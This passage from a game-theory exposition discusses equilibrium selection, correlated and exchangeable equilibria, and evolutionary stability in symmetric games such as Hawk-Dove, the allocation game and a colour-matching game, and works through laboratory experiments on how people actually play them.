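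Dropping payoff dominance would fix this example, but van Damme gives others that it would not fix. In one, risk dominance is cyclic among three equilibria, and the procedure again selects one that repeated deletion eliminates. Game theorists disagree about whether a solution should always survive such deletion, so how much this counts against the theory is debatable. In the game above, both players would prefer Y.

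### The logit path

Another way to select an equilibrium is to start with players who choose at random and gradually make them more sensitive to payoffs. In the logit version of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, the probability of each action is proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff of the action)

All players respond to one another in this way. At λ = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows they get closer to always choosing a best response. The solutions form a path that starts at the uniform profile, and the selected equilibrium is the one at the end of this path.

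In the allocation game, a symmetric solution satisfies

ln[q/(1 − q)] = λ(2 − 3q)

where q is the probability of High. The left side rises with q and the right side never does, so there is exactly one symmetric solution for every λ. It moves from 1/2 at λ = 0 to 0.6 at about λ = 2 and 0.65 at about λ = 12, and it approaches 2/3. The path stays symmetric because players with the same payoffs and the same expectations respond in the same way. Once λ passes about 1.4, asymmetric solutions branch off towards the two pure equilibria, but players who start out alike and always respond alike don't reach them.

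In the stag hunt, the path leads to hare, because stag is worth only 2 on average against an opponent who chooses at random. In the colour game, players who choose uniformly name red with probability 1/4, so red is worth 2.5 on average and each of the other colours is worth 3. The players therefore move away from red, and the path ends at the even mixture of yellow, blue and green, which is worth 4 instead of the 10 they would get if both named red.

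This depends on how we count the options. If the players see only two, "name red" and "name one of the others at random", they start by choosing red half the time. Red is then worth 5 and the alternative 2, so the logit path leads to red. This two-option description fits players who can't tell the other three colours apart. An analyst who uses the logit path should therefore first decide which options the players see.

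### Global games

In a global game, each player receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal about the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global games and equilibrium selection*, showed that in games with two players and two actions, even very small errors in these signals can select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose a hare is worth x, where x is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and hunting stag together is still worth 4. Each player sees x plus a small independent error.

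- A player whose signal is above 4 hunts hare, because hare is then expected to pay more than stag ever can.
- A player whose signal is exactly 4 thinks the other's signal is as likely to be above 4 as below it. The other will therefore hunt hare with probability at least 1/2, which makes stag worth at most 2. Hare is worth 4, so this player hunts hare too, as does anyone whose signal is slightly lower.
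- The same argument applies at the new boundary and pushes it down again. It stops at 2, where hare is no longer worth more than an even chance of 4.

A similar argument starts from negative signals, where stag is always better, and shows that players hunt stag whenever their signal is below 2. Combined with the previous argument, this means they hunt hare above 2 and stag below it. When x is 3, as in the original game, both players hunt hare even though they are almost certain that hunting stag together would give a higher payoff. Some models of evolving populations also favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

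Rules that agree for two players give different answers when there are more. Suppose n players each choose between a safe action that pays x and a risky one that pays 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise. The table shows how low x must be for each rule to select the risky equilibrium.

| Players | Product of losses | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Global game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 0.50 | Below 0.50 | Below 0.50 |
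| 3 | Below 0.50 | Below 0.38 | Below 0.33 |
| 5 | Below 0.50 | Below 0.28 | Below 0.20 |
| 10 | Below 0.50 | Below 0.18 | Below 0.10 |

Risk dominance here requires (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x, and the global game requires x < 1/n. Van Damme and Carlsson find it counterintuitive that the product of losses does not depend on the number of players. Their objection seems right, since it is harder to rely on nine partners than on one. Adding noise also has some experimental support. In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998) obtain unique solutions for a related class of symmetric games, and these agree with the results of a well-known experiment.

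### Uncertainty near a symmetric game

Global games have a different effect on the allocation game, where neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other. One variant of the game adds a number θ to Player 1's payoff from High and subtracts θ from Player 2's payoff from High, whatever the opponent does. At θ = 0, this is the ordinary allocation game. If θ is even slightly positive, the equilibrium in which Player 1 takes High is risk-dominant, and if θ is slightly negative, the other one is.

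Suppose that each player sees θ with a small error. If θ is further from zero than the largest possible error, the players almost always coordinate, and the player whom θ favours gets the better role. If θ is exactly zero, the errors determine their choices. With uniformly distributed errors, each player then chooses High about 59% of the time, and they fail to coordinate about half the time, although neither randomises deliberately. A player whose signal is at the boundary between High and Low expects the opponent to choose High with probability 2/3, the same probability as in the mixed equilibrium.

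Harsanyi's model, which gives each player tiny private payoffs, leads to the mixed equilibrium. Van Damme notes that this model and a global game look alike but have completely different results. In Harsanyi's model, a player's private payoffs reveal nothing about the opponent's. In a global game, both players' signals are about the same fact, so they are correlated, and the players can use them to coordinate on roles whenever θ is clearly different from zero. An analyst therefore needs to know what the players are uncertain about, as well as how uncertain they are.

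Without uncertainty, a small change in the payoffs can change the solution abruptly. If the good role is worth 2.01 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2, the products of losses are 2.01 and 2. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure then gives Player 1 the good role with certainty, although it selects the mixed equilibrium when both values are 2. Two strangers seem unlikely to rely on a difference of 0.01, especially if they aren't sure that the other has noticed it.

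### Why players should name red

In the colour game, most criteria for choosing among the three candidates select red. Red payoff-dominates the other two. It also risk-dominates the even mixture if we treat "name one of the others at random" as a single option, since the product of losses is 100 for red and 16 for the mixture.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure reaches red by a longer route. It starts with the four matches as candidates and discards red, because matching on red pays 10 and matching on any other colour pays 12. Yellow, blue and green then tie, so the procedure applies tracing to their average and arrives at the even mixture of the three. It then compares this mixture with red and selects red, because red pays 10 and the mixture pays 4.

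| Criterion | Selected in the colour game |
|---|---|
| Perfect or proper equilibrium | All three candidates |
| Payoff dominance | Red |
| Risk dominance against the even mixture | Red |
| Harsanyi and Selten's procedure | Red |
| Logit path with four separate colours | Even mixture of yellow, blue and green |
| Logit path with the other colours merged | Red |

Players who name red give up a possible 12, which is worth doing unless they have a good enough cue. If a cue leads them to match on one of the other colours with probability m, their expected payoff is 12m. This exceeds the 10 from red only if m is above 5/6, so a vague sense that yellow is the obvious choice is not enough.

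The symmetry disappears if the three payoffs of 12 become 11.9, 12 and 12.1. Players who know the payoffs exactly can then tell the three colours apart, and both do best by matching on the colour worth 12.1, which is the match Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects. But according to Tewolde and colleagues, van Damme argued in *Equilibrium selection in team games* (1996) that even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to name red.

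Even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can make naming the colour that looks best worse than naming red. Suppose that each player sees each of the three payoffs with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.06, and names the colour that looks best. Each picks the wrong colour about one time in eight, so they match about 78% of the time and earn about 9.5 on average, less than the 10 they would get from red. An error of 0.06 is only half a percent of the payoff, but it is more than half of the 0.1 gap between the best colour and the next.

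With much smaller errors, the players would nearly always agree on the best colour, and red would no longer be the better choice by this calculation. An analyst should therefore check whether the players know the payoffs accurately enough to detect the differences between them reliably. If they don't, it is safer to treat the payoffs as equal.

### A test against human choices

Manning and Horton's benchmark for predicting what people do was a version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure modified to always select a symmetric equilibrium. They drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320. In each game, two players choose whole numbers and earn points based on their own number, plus a bonus that depends on both. In one game, players choose from 5 to 14 and earn their number minus two, plus 10 each if the numbers differ by exactly 6. After exclusions, the sample was 4,249 people, who each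 played one game.

The procedure produced a prediction for 1,487 games. Of these, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, which leaves 1,020. Manning and Horton report that "among the remaining games", the procedure selected payoff-dominant equilibria in 328 and risk-dominant equilibria in 1,026. Since 1,026 is more than 1,020, at least one of the figures or the description must be wrong. If the counts instead refer to all 1,487 games, they add up to only 1,354, so the two groups may or may not overlap, and we can't tell how often the two criteria agreed.

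The selected equilibria did not predict people's choices well. Manning and Horton were mainly interested in language-model agents instructed to reason strategically. On average, these agents gave people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as the selected equilibria did, but only 1.22 times as much as a uniform guess over the available numbers. The uniform guess therefore gave those choices about 13% more probability than the equilibria did, even though Manning and Horton had mixed 20% random play into the equilibrium predictions. Part of the reason may be that 59% of the selected equilibria were pure, and a prediction concentrated on one number scores badly whenever people choose another. The equilibria did better, however, than a standard model of limited strategic reasoning. People were playing these unfamiliar games for the first time, so they had no experience from which to judge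 which equilibrium others would expect.

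## Shared signals: correlated and exchangeable equilibria

The criteria for choosing among equilibria all assumed that players who randomise do so independently. In the allocation game, this independence is why symmetric play so often ends in a collision. The players can avoid collisions by following a shared coin. On heads, Player 1 takes High and Player 2 takes Low, and on tails they do the reverse. Each expects a payoff of 1.5, just as when a coin toss decided who would be Player 1. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

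This arrangement's distribution over outcomes is symmetric, because (High, Low) and (Low, High) still have probability 1/2 each if the players swap places. But neither outcome is symmetric, so the arrangement meets a symmetry requirement that applies to the distribution but not one that applies to each outcome.

### Correlated equilibrium

The coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In its usual form, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know, and privately recommends to each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that the mediator recommends aᵢ to player i and a₋ᵢ to the others. For every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative b, the condition is

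Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent. Aumann's original version had no mediator. As Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, explain, each player instead had partial information about the state of the world, but the two versions allow the same distributions of play.

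The coin would work even if the mediator announced the result to both players, provided they knew who was Player 1. Other correlated equilibria need privacy. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, use a version of Chicken in which both players get 7 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each goes straight with probability 2/5 and expects 5.4. A fair coin between the two pure equilibria gives 6. A mediator who chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which somebody swerves can give (3 + 7 + 9)/3, or about 6.33:

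- A player who hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve", so obeying pays 9 and disobeying pays 7.
- A player who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying pays 5 on average and disobeying pays 4.5.

If the mediator announced the whole combination, the plan would fail whenever both were supposed to swerve, because each could get 9 instead of 7 by going straight.

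In the allocation game, write a for the probability of (High, High), b for the probability of (High, Low), which by symmetry is also that of (Low, High), and c for the probability of (Low, Low). A player who hears "High" should obey if 2b ≥ a, and a player who hears "Low" should obey if b ≥ 2c. So the symmetric correlated equilibria are the distributions with

a ≤ 2b and c ≤ b/2

Each player's expected payoff is 3b. The coin gives the largest possible b, 1/2, and the mixed equilibrium gives the smallest, 2/9. The equilibrium that symmetry seemed to require is therefore the worst symmetric correlated equilibrium.

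Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) show in *Extreme Equilibria* that in a symmetric game with at least three players, any symmetric mixed equilibrium does worse than some symmetric correlated one for almost any goal a planner might have. They illustrate the idea by counting. If n players have two actions each, there are at most 2n obedience conditions, and a correlated equilibrium that is uniquely best for some linear goal uses at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. An equilibrium in which everyone mixes uses all 2ⁿ, which exceeds 2n + 1 once n reaches 3. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten people, for example, a mediator can name one volunteer at random, which raises everyone's expected payoff from 3 to 3.9 with the payoffs used earlier.

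Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, also based the concept on individual rationality. If the players start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff given their information, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich cite Faruk Gul's objection that a common prior is hard to justify, though a mediator who announces the distribution supplies one. Aumann's argument does not imply that the players' choices are independent, so it does not lead to the mixed equilibrium in particular.

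### What the coin requires

Suppose two strangers in the allocation game both see a coin land heads. The rule "on heads, Player 1 takes High" doesn't help them if neither knows who Player 1 is. Each can decide only what to do after heads, and if they use the same rule, they still face the original game.

The coin therefore works only if the players already share roles, such as numbers on a screen or a convention about who goes first, or if some device gives them different messages, for example by handing one a slip marked "High" and the other a slip marked "Low". The players don't have to know how they differ, but the device has to treat them differently. The adviser that Kuzmics and colleagues imagine cannot do this, because everyone hears the same announcement.

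In the colour game, a public signal is enough for the players to do better than by both naming red. If a lamp lights up yellow, blue or green at random and both players name that colour, each gets 12 instead of 10. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this still respects the game's symmetries, since the three matches are equally likely. A signal that both players see and interpret in the same way can break a symmetry between actions, but not one between players.

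### Exchangeable equilibrium

Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2014), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, turn this limit into a solution concept for symmetric two-player games. An exchangeable equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which, given the value of some hidden variable, the players draw their actions independently from the same mixed strategy. The players may know this value exactly, partly or not at all.

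Their main reason is that identical decision-makers can differ only through chance. Two such players might base their actions on tomorrow's weather. If they read the same forecast, their actions can match perfectly. If each takes their own measurements, their actions match less closely. In both cases, they measure the same thing with the same kind of instrument and interpret the result alike. A coin that sends one of them to High and the other to Low does not fit this description.

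In a second argument, the players come from a large conference of game theorists who are all named Alice. Any two of them may have to play a game with two actions, which they win only by choosing different ones. If the coin described their play, any two Alices would always choose differently. But among any three Alices, at least two must choose the same action, and those two could have been the players. So the coin cannot describe how a pair from this pool will play.

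Stein and colleagues also describe a pile of identical-looking sealed envelopes, each containing a recommended action. The two players each open a different envelope. In the allocation game, a pile of two envelopes, one High and one Low, works as well as the coin. Larger piles are less useful because a player can infer less about the other's recommendation from their own. For each pile size, the table gives the best pile whose recommendations the players would follow.

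| Envelopes in the pile | Marked High | Players take different roles | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 66 | 45% | 0.68 |
| No limit | Two-thirds | 44% | 0.67 |

Exchangeable equilibria work however large the pile is. The number of players matters in a similar way when N people choose between two restaurants and each prefers the emptier one. If N is even, a plan that sends a random half to each restaurant is a symmetric correlated equilibrium. But the plan can't be extended symmetrically to one more person, so it depends on everyone knowing N.

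Every lottery over symmetric Nash equilibria is an exchangeable equilibrium, and every exchangeable equilibrium is a symmetric correlated equilibrium. If the game has an asymmetric Nash equilibrium, some symmetric correlated equilibria are not exchangeable, such as an even lottery between that equilibrium and its mirror image. The definition of exchangeable equilibrium extends to any number of players and any group of symmetries. *Error in Nash existence proof* (Stein, 2010) reports a mistake in an attempt to prove Nash's theorem using exchangeable equilibria, but the mistake does not affect the extended definition.

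Rationality does not require exchangeability. Stein and colleagues accept that players named Alice and Bob, who know each other's names, could use the names to take different roles. Their concept is for players who can react only to the outside world, not to facts about each other.

### No gain in the allocation game

For such players, a hidden variable is no help in the allocation game. Let X be the probability of High given the hidden variable, so that X itself varies at random. Both players use the same X and choose independently, which gives

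a = E[X²], b = E[X(1 − X)], c = E[(1 − X)²]

where E is the average over the hidden variable. A little algebra shows that ac − b² is the variance of X. A variance is never negative, so exchangeability requires

ac ≥ b²

But the obedience conditions were a ≤ 2b and c ≤ b/2, and multiplying them gives ac ≤ b². Both can hold only if ac = b². The variance of X is then zero, so the players choose High with the same probability whatever the hidden variable is. Since b cannot be 0, both obedience conditions must also hold with equality. The probabilities add up to 1, so

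a + 2b + c = 2b + 2b + b/2 = 1

and hence b = 2/9, a = 4/9 and c = 1/9. These are the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium.

This is because a shared influence can only make the players' choices more alike, while they do better in the allocation game by choosing differently. Stein and colleagues prove more generally that in every symmetric two-player game with two actions per player, the exchangeable equilibria are just the lotteries over symmetric Nash equilibria.

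### A game in which a hidden variable helps

With three actions, players can do better. Stein and colleagues give the following symmetric game, where the table shows a player's own payoff.

| | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 | Opponent chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No symmetric Nash equilibrium gives a payoff above 1. Actions 1 and 3 never give more than 1, so in an equilibrium with a higher payoff, action 2 would have to be the only best response. Both players would then always choose 2, which gives exactly 1.

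Now suppose a hidden variable takes the value "two" with probability 5/7 and "three" with probability 2/7. Each player makes a separate measurement, which reveals the value with probability 7/8 and is otherwise inconclusive. Players who learn the value choose the matching action, 2 or 3, and players whose measurement is inconclusive choose action 1.

A player with a clear result does best to follow it. A player with an inconclusive one still thinks "two" has probability 5/7, and expects 7/8 from action 1. Action 2 would give 9/8 if the value is "two" but only 1/4 if it is "three", which also averages 7/8. So nobody gains by deviating, and each player expects 17/16. The scheme depends on the players' uncertainty, because those with an inconclusive measurement would switch to action 2 if they learned that the value was "two".

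The gain of 1/16 is small. A mediator who can send the players different messages could assign them actions 1 and 2 at random, which is a symmetric correlated equilibrium worth 1.5 to each.

An analyst who requires a "symmetric" solution therefore has to say whether the symmetry applies to the product of the players' independent strategies, their strategies given a hidden variable, or only the joint distribution of their actions.

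| What must be symmetric | Solution concept | Payoff in the allocation game | Payoff in the three-action game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent strategies | Symmetric Nash equilibrium | 2/3 | At most 1 |
| Strategies given a hidden variable | Exchangeable equilibrium | 2/3 | 17/16 is possible |
| Joint distribution of actions | Symmetric correlated equilibrium | Up to 3/2 | Up to 3/2 |

As with frames, the right choice depends on the players' situation. Players with no common source of information have only the first option. Strangers who observe the same world can use the second. They can use the third only if something can distinguish between them, whether or not they can do so themselves.

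### Whether people follow recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich tested several devices on 192 people, mostly students, using the version of Chicken described above. Each person played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Without recommendations, the overall results were close to the symmetric Nash equilibrium. Both players went straight 16% of the time, as predicted, and both swerved 34% of the time, compared with a predicted 36%. Sessions varied, though, and play in nine of the sixteen leaned towards one of the pure equilibria.

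When players received recommendations, each group used one of four devices. The table's third column shows how often players in the mixed equilibrium would have matched the recommendations by chance.

| Device | Recommendations followed | Matched by accident | Payoff if all obey | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between the pure equilibria | 67% | 50% | 6.00 | 5.65 |
| Three outcomes equally likely | 73% | 53% | 6.33 | 5.44 |
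| A correlated equilibrium with low payoffs | 54% | 48% | 4.80 | 5.18 |
| High payoffs, but not an equilibrium | 60% | 58% | 6.80 | 5.35 |
| No recommendations | | | | 5.39 |

People largely ignored the fourth device, which offered the highest payoffs but gave them a reason to disobey, so they were not simply obeying the experimenter. They also made little use of the third, although it was a correlated equilibrium. The first two devices changed behaviour, but the differences in average payoffs among the four were not statistically significant.

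With the coin, people followed 78% of the recommendations to swerve but only 57% of those to go straight, perhaps because going straight, though it is the favoured role, risks getting nothing. At these rates, following either recommendation was still the better choice. In the allocation game, however, a player who hears "Low" should obey only if the other will take High with probability at least 2/3. If only 57% of those who heard "High" obeyed, the players who heard "Low" would do better to choose High, and the arrangement would start to break down. The comparison is rough, because High carries a different risk from going straight. But Forges and Ray report a 2018 experiment by Nejat Anbarci and colleagues on games like the Battle of the Sexes, where people became less likely to follow recommendations as the payoffs of the two roles grew more unequal.

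## Populations: when symmetric equilibria are stable

Animals that contest a territory have no mediator to advise them and don't calculate equilibria, but their behaviour can still reach one. Evolutionary game theory explains how by replacing each player with a large population whose members meet at random, and assuming that actions with higher payoffs become more common. In biology this happens through reproduction, and in human societies through imitation and learning. Whether a symmetric equilibrium is stable under this process depends on who meets whom and what they can tell about each other.

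### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price introduced the main concept in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population uses it, no rare mutant strategy can spread. Let u(x, y) again be the payoff from using x against an opponent who uses y. In Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the condition is that for every other strategy y, one of the following holds:

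- u(x, x) > u(y, x)
- u(x, x) = u(y, x) and u(x, y) > u(y, y)

While mutants are rare, almost every opponent uses x, so the first line usually determines which strategy does better. If x and y do equally well against x, the result depends on the few meetings with mutants.

Both players use x in this definition, so an evolutionarily stable strategy always gives a symmetric equilibrium, but not every symmetric equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. In the colour game, a population that mixes evenly over yellow, blue and green earns 4. A mutant who always names yellow also earns 4 against the mixture. Against another such mutant it earns 12, while the mixture earns only 4, so yellow spreads. The even mixture is both a perfect and a proper equilibrium, so evolutionary stability is the stricter test here. Always naming any single colour, including red, is stable. If nobody can tell yellow, blue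 and green apart, the yellow mutant can't exist, and the even mixture is also stable.

### Hawk-Dove in one population

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth v. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets injured, and a Dove displays but retreats from a fight. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning v or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by c, where c is greater than v. Two Doves each have an even chance of getting the resource without a fight. The table gives an animal's own average payoff.

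| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (v − c)/2 | v |
| Dove | 0 | v/2 |

If a share s of the population plays Hawk, the advantage of Hawk over Dove is

s(v − c)/2 + (1 − s)v/2 = (v − cs)/2

which is zero at s = v/c. Every strategy does equally well against this mixture, so the second line of the definition has to decide. Against mutants who play Hawk with probability y, the mixture does better than the mutants do by

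(v/c − y) × (v − cy)/2 = (c/2)(v/c − y)²

This is positive for every y other than v/c, so the mixture is evolutionarily stable. Neither pure strategy is stable, because a lone Dove among Hawks does better than the Hawks do, and a lone Hawk among Doves does better than the Doves do.

The allocation game works the same way. The mixture's margin over mutants who choose High with probability y is 3(2/3 − y)², so choosing High with probability 2/3 is stable. When High becomes too common, Low gets a higher payoff and spreads. This answers the objection that players have no incentive to mix in the right proportions, because in a population they don't need one. As with the early risers and night owls, individuals don't have to randomise either, since each can always choose the same action. But Maynard Smith and Parker caution that with more than two actions, the definition is only a rough guide to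 whether a population of such specialists is stable.

### Hawk-Dove between two populations

A standard model of how such a population changes is the replicator dynamic, in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In one population, the share of Hawks follows

ds/dt = ½ s(1 − s)(v − cs)

The share of hawks, s, rises when it is below v/c and falls when it is above, so the population returns to the mixture after any disturbance that leaves some of each type.

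Now suppose that there are two populations and that members of each meet only members of the other. The payoffs are the same as before, but the success of Hawks in one population depends on the share of Hawks in the other:

ds₁/dt = ½ s₁(1 − s₁)(v − cs₂)

ds₂/dt = ½ s₂(1 − s₂)(v − cs₁)

The mixture is still an equilibrium if both populations adopt it. To see whether it is stable, let d₁ and d₂ be small deviations of the two shares from v/c. To a first approximation,

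dd₁/dt = −k × d₂ and dd₂/dt = −k × d₁, where k = (v/2)(1 − v/c)

Adding these equations shows that d₁ + d₂ shrinks at rate k, and subtracting them shows that d₁ − d₂ grows at the same rate. The mixture is therefore a saddle point. The populations approach it only if their shares of Hawks are exactly equal, and otherwise move away. A few extra Hawks in population 1 make Dove the better choice in population 2. As Hawks become rarer there, Hawk becomes the better choice in population 1, so the initial difference grows. In a single population, extra Hawks would meet one another more often, which would make Dove the better choice and bring the share of Hawks back down.

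The process ends with one population all Hawks and the other all Doves. Both versions of this outcome are stable, since anyone who switched would get a lower payoff. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, show that this conclusion holds, under mild technical conditions, for any process in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common, not just for the replicator equations. Once the share of Hawks is above v/c in one population and below it in the other, neither share can cross back.

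Economists face a similar problem when they ask how identical firms respond to a new tax. Hefti (2016), in *Symmetric Stability in Symmetric Games*, calls an equilibrium symmetrically stable if the players return to it after a disturbance that moves them all equally. This is much easier to check than full stability, and it may be enough for a tax that affects every firm alike. But a symmetrically stable equilibrium can still be unstable when players move by different amounts, as happens to the mixture when there are two populations.

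### A laboratory test

Oprea and colleagues tested these predictions with v = 12 and c = 18. They added 3 to every payoff, so two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove got 15 while the Dove got 3. In the mixed equilibrium, two-thirds of players choose Hawk and everyone averages 5.

The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The computer gave each student a random starting action, and students could then switch as often as they liked while their earnings accumulated. In ten of the periods, each student played against everybody else in the session. In the other ten, the session was split into two fixed halves, and each student played only against the students in the other half. Four sessions started with one kind of matching and four with the other. The instructions described both kinds,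 but the students were not told which one applied or when it changed, and the screen looked the same throughout.

The table compares the theory's predictions with the estimated values at the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum possible. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| | One population, predicted | One population, measured | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, measured |
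|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk play between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The predicted gap of 21 points in one population is due to chance, since one half of a small group will usually contain more Hawks than the other. With one population, the results closely match the symmetric equilibrium, even though that equilibrium wastes almost half of the possible earnings. With two populations, the same people moved most of the way towards an asymmetric equilibrium in which half of them earn a fifth as much as the others.

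The random starting actions affected which half became the Hawks. In 19 periods, they clearly favoured the half that had ended the previous period more hawkish, and that half kept its role 17 times. In 20 periods, they clearly favoured the other half, and the previously more hawkish half kept its role only 9 times.

The students had no shared names for their roles and didn't know which half they were in. Each could respond to the opponents they faced, and the fixed matching turned those responses into roles. An analyst who looked only for visible labels would have missed these roles. Developing them seems to take time and frequent feedback, though. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds per game, play between two populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in 14% of cases.

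### Owners and intruders

Roles can also exist within a single population, as when one animal found a territory first and the other arrived later. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubt that any real difference is completely uncorrelated, since an owner has often invested in its territory and has more to lose. They study the uncorrelated case to show that convention can settle contests even without differences in strength or payoff.

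Suppose each animal is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder and can see which it is. With v = 12 and c = 18, and without the extra 3, a population that ignores roles and plays the mixture earns 2 per contest. Consider a mutant that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder:

- Against the mixture, the mutant also earns 2, because every action does.
- Against another mutant, it gets 12 as owner and 0 as intruder, which averages 6.
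- The mixture gets 10 as owner and −2 as intruder against a mutant, which averages 4.

A mutant that fights when it is the owner and retreats when it is the intruder does as well as the mixture against the mixture, and better than the mixture against other such mutants, so the mixture is no longer evolutionarily stable. This owner's convention is stable, and so is the reverse, in which intruders fight and owners retreat.

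Reinhard Selten proved a general theorem about such contests in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten, 1978), which appeared in a journal in 1980. If two opponents always have different roles and can condition their behaviour on them, only a strict equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable. Strict equilibria are pure, so this excludes every mixture. Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) include a proof. The idea is to suppose that the population plays x in role 1 and y in role 2, and that some other action x′ does just as well as x against y. A mutant that plays x′ in role 1 and y in role 2 then does as well as everyone else, both against the population and against other mutants. In role 1 it faces y, against which x and x′ are equally good, and in role 2 it plays y like everyone else. The second line of the definition therefore fails, and the mutant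 can spread by drift.

In a one-population contest without roles, the mixture is stable because mutants that play Hawk too often do badly when they meet each other. With roles, a mutant that changes only its behaviour as owner avoids this loss, because owners never meet other owners. The theorem requires that opponents' roles always differ. If two intruders sometimes reach an empty territory together, they face the original symmetric game, and playing Hawk with probability v/c can be stable for those meetings.

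*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, when roles don't affect payoffs, the stable patterns of play in Selten's model are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying any recommendation lowers a player's expected payoff. Nature assigns the roles, which replace the mediator's signals. In the allocation game, stable play can give any average payoff above 2/3 and up to 3/2. The only symmetric correlated equilibrium payoff excluded is 2/3, which the mixed equilibrium gives.

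Neither result selects between the owner's convention and its reverse. Maynard Smith and Parker show in a model of waiting contests that, if owners have more to gain, both conventions can still be stable, but a population that starts by ignoring roles will evolve towards the one in which owners persist. Parker and Rubenstein add, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, that each convention is stable only if an animal that does fight does enough damage to its opponent. Fights don't normally occur while everyone follows the convention, so selection can do little to maintain this threat.

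### Voters without fixed roles

The theory predicts symmetric play when people from one pool keep meeting in anonymous groups. *A case of evolutionarily stable attainable equilibrium in the laboratory* (Kuzmics and Rodenburger, 2019), the published version of the voting study described earlier, tests this prediction with data from a 1993 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues. The experimenters repeatedly reshuffled the two electorates of 14 and gave everyone a new type each time. The candidate with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random.

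| Voters in each electorate | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of type A | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |
| 4 of type B | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| 6 of type C | $0.40 | $0.40 | $1.40 |

Type C voters should always vote for C. The other eight can defeat C only by concentrating their votes on either A or B, but they disagree about which. Swapping A with B, and the A voters with the B voters, leaves the game unchanged. In an attainable equilibrium, all eight therefore vote for their own favourite with the same probability x. Setting aside dominated votes, there are three such equilibria, with x equal to 0, 1 and 0.6615.

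Only the third equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. If all eight vote for their favourites, C wins by six votes to four and four, and no single voter can change that. But suppose voters occasionally switch between A and B. If one A voter switches, B has five votes, and another A voter can force a tie with C by also voting for B. Two B voters must switch before an A voter can force a tie by voting for A. An A voter therefore does better by voting for B, and the population moves away from x = 1. A similar argument rules out x = 0.

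Voters of these types chose their favourite in 211 of their 372 votes for A or B, or 56.7%. This is close to the predicted 66.15%, but Kuzmics and Rodenburger could reject the exact prediction. They found no sign that voters used the order of the ballot to coordinate, although A was always listed first. They then calculated how much voters would have to value the $0.90 prize for 56.7% to be an equilibrium. If the $1.20 and $0.20 prizes are worth 1.20 and 0.20 to voters, the $0.90 prize would have to be worth 1.07, which would mean that voters were risk-averse.

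This adjustment was made to fit the first set of data, so the real test was a second session, in which people answered an opinion poll before each vote. The table shows how A and B voters answered the poll.

| Poll answer | Predicted without risk aversion | Predicted with risk aversion | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 79.6% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Second favourite | 7.2% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
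| C or abstain | 13.2% | 15.9% | 15.6% |

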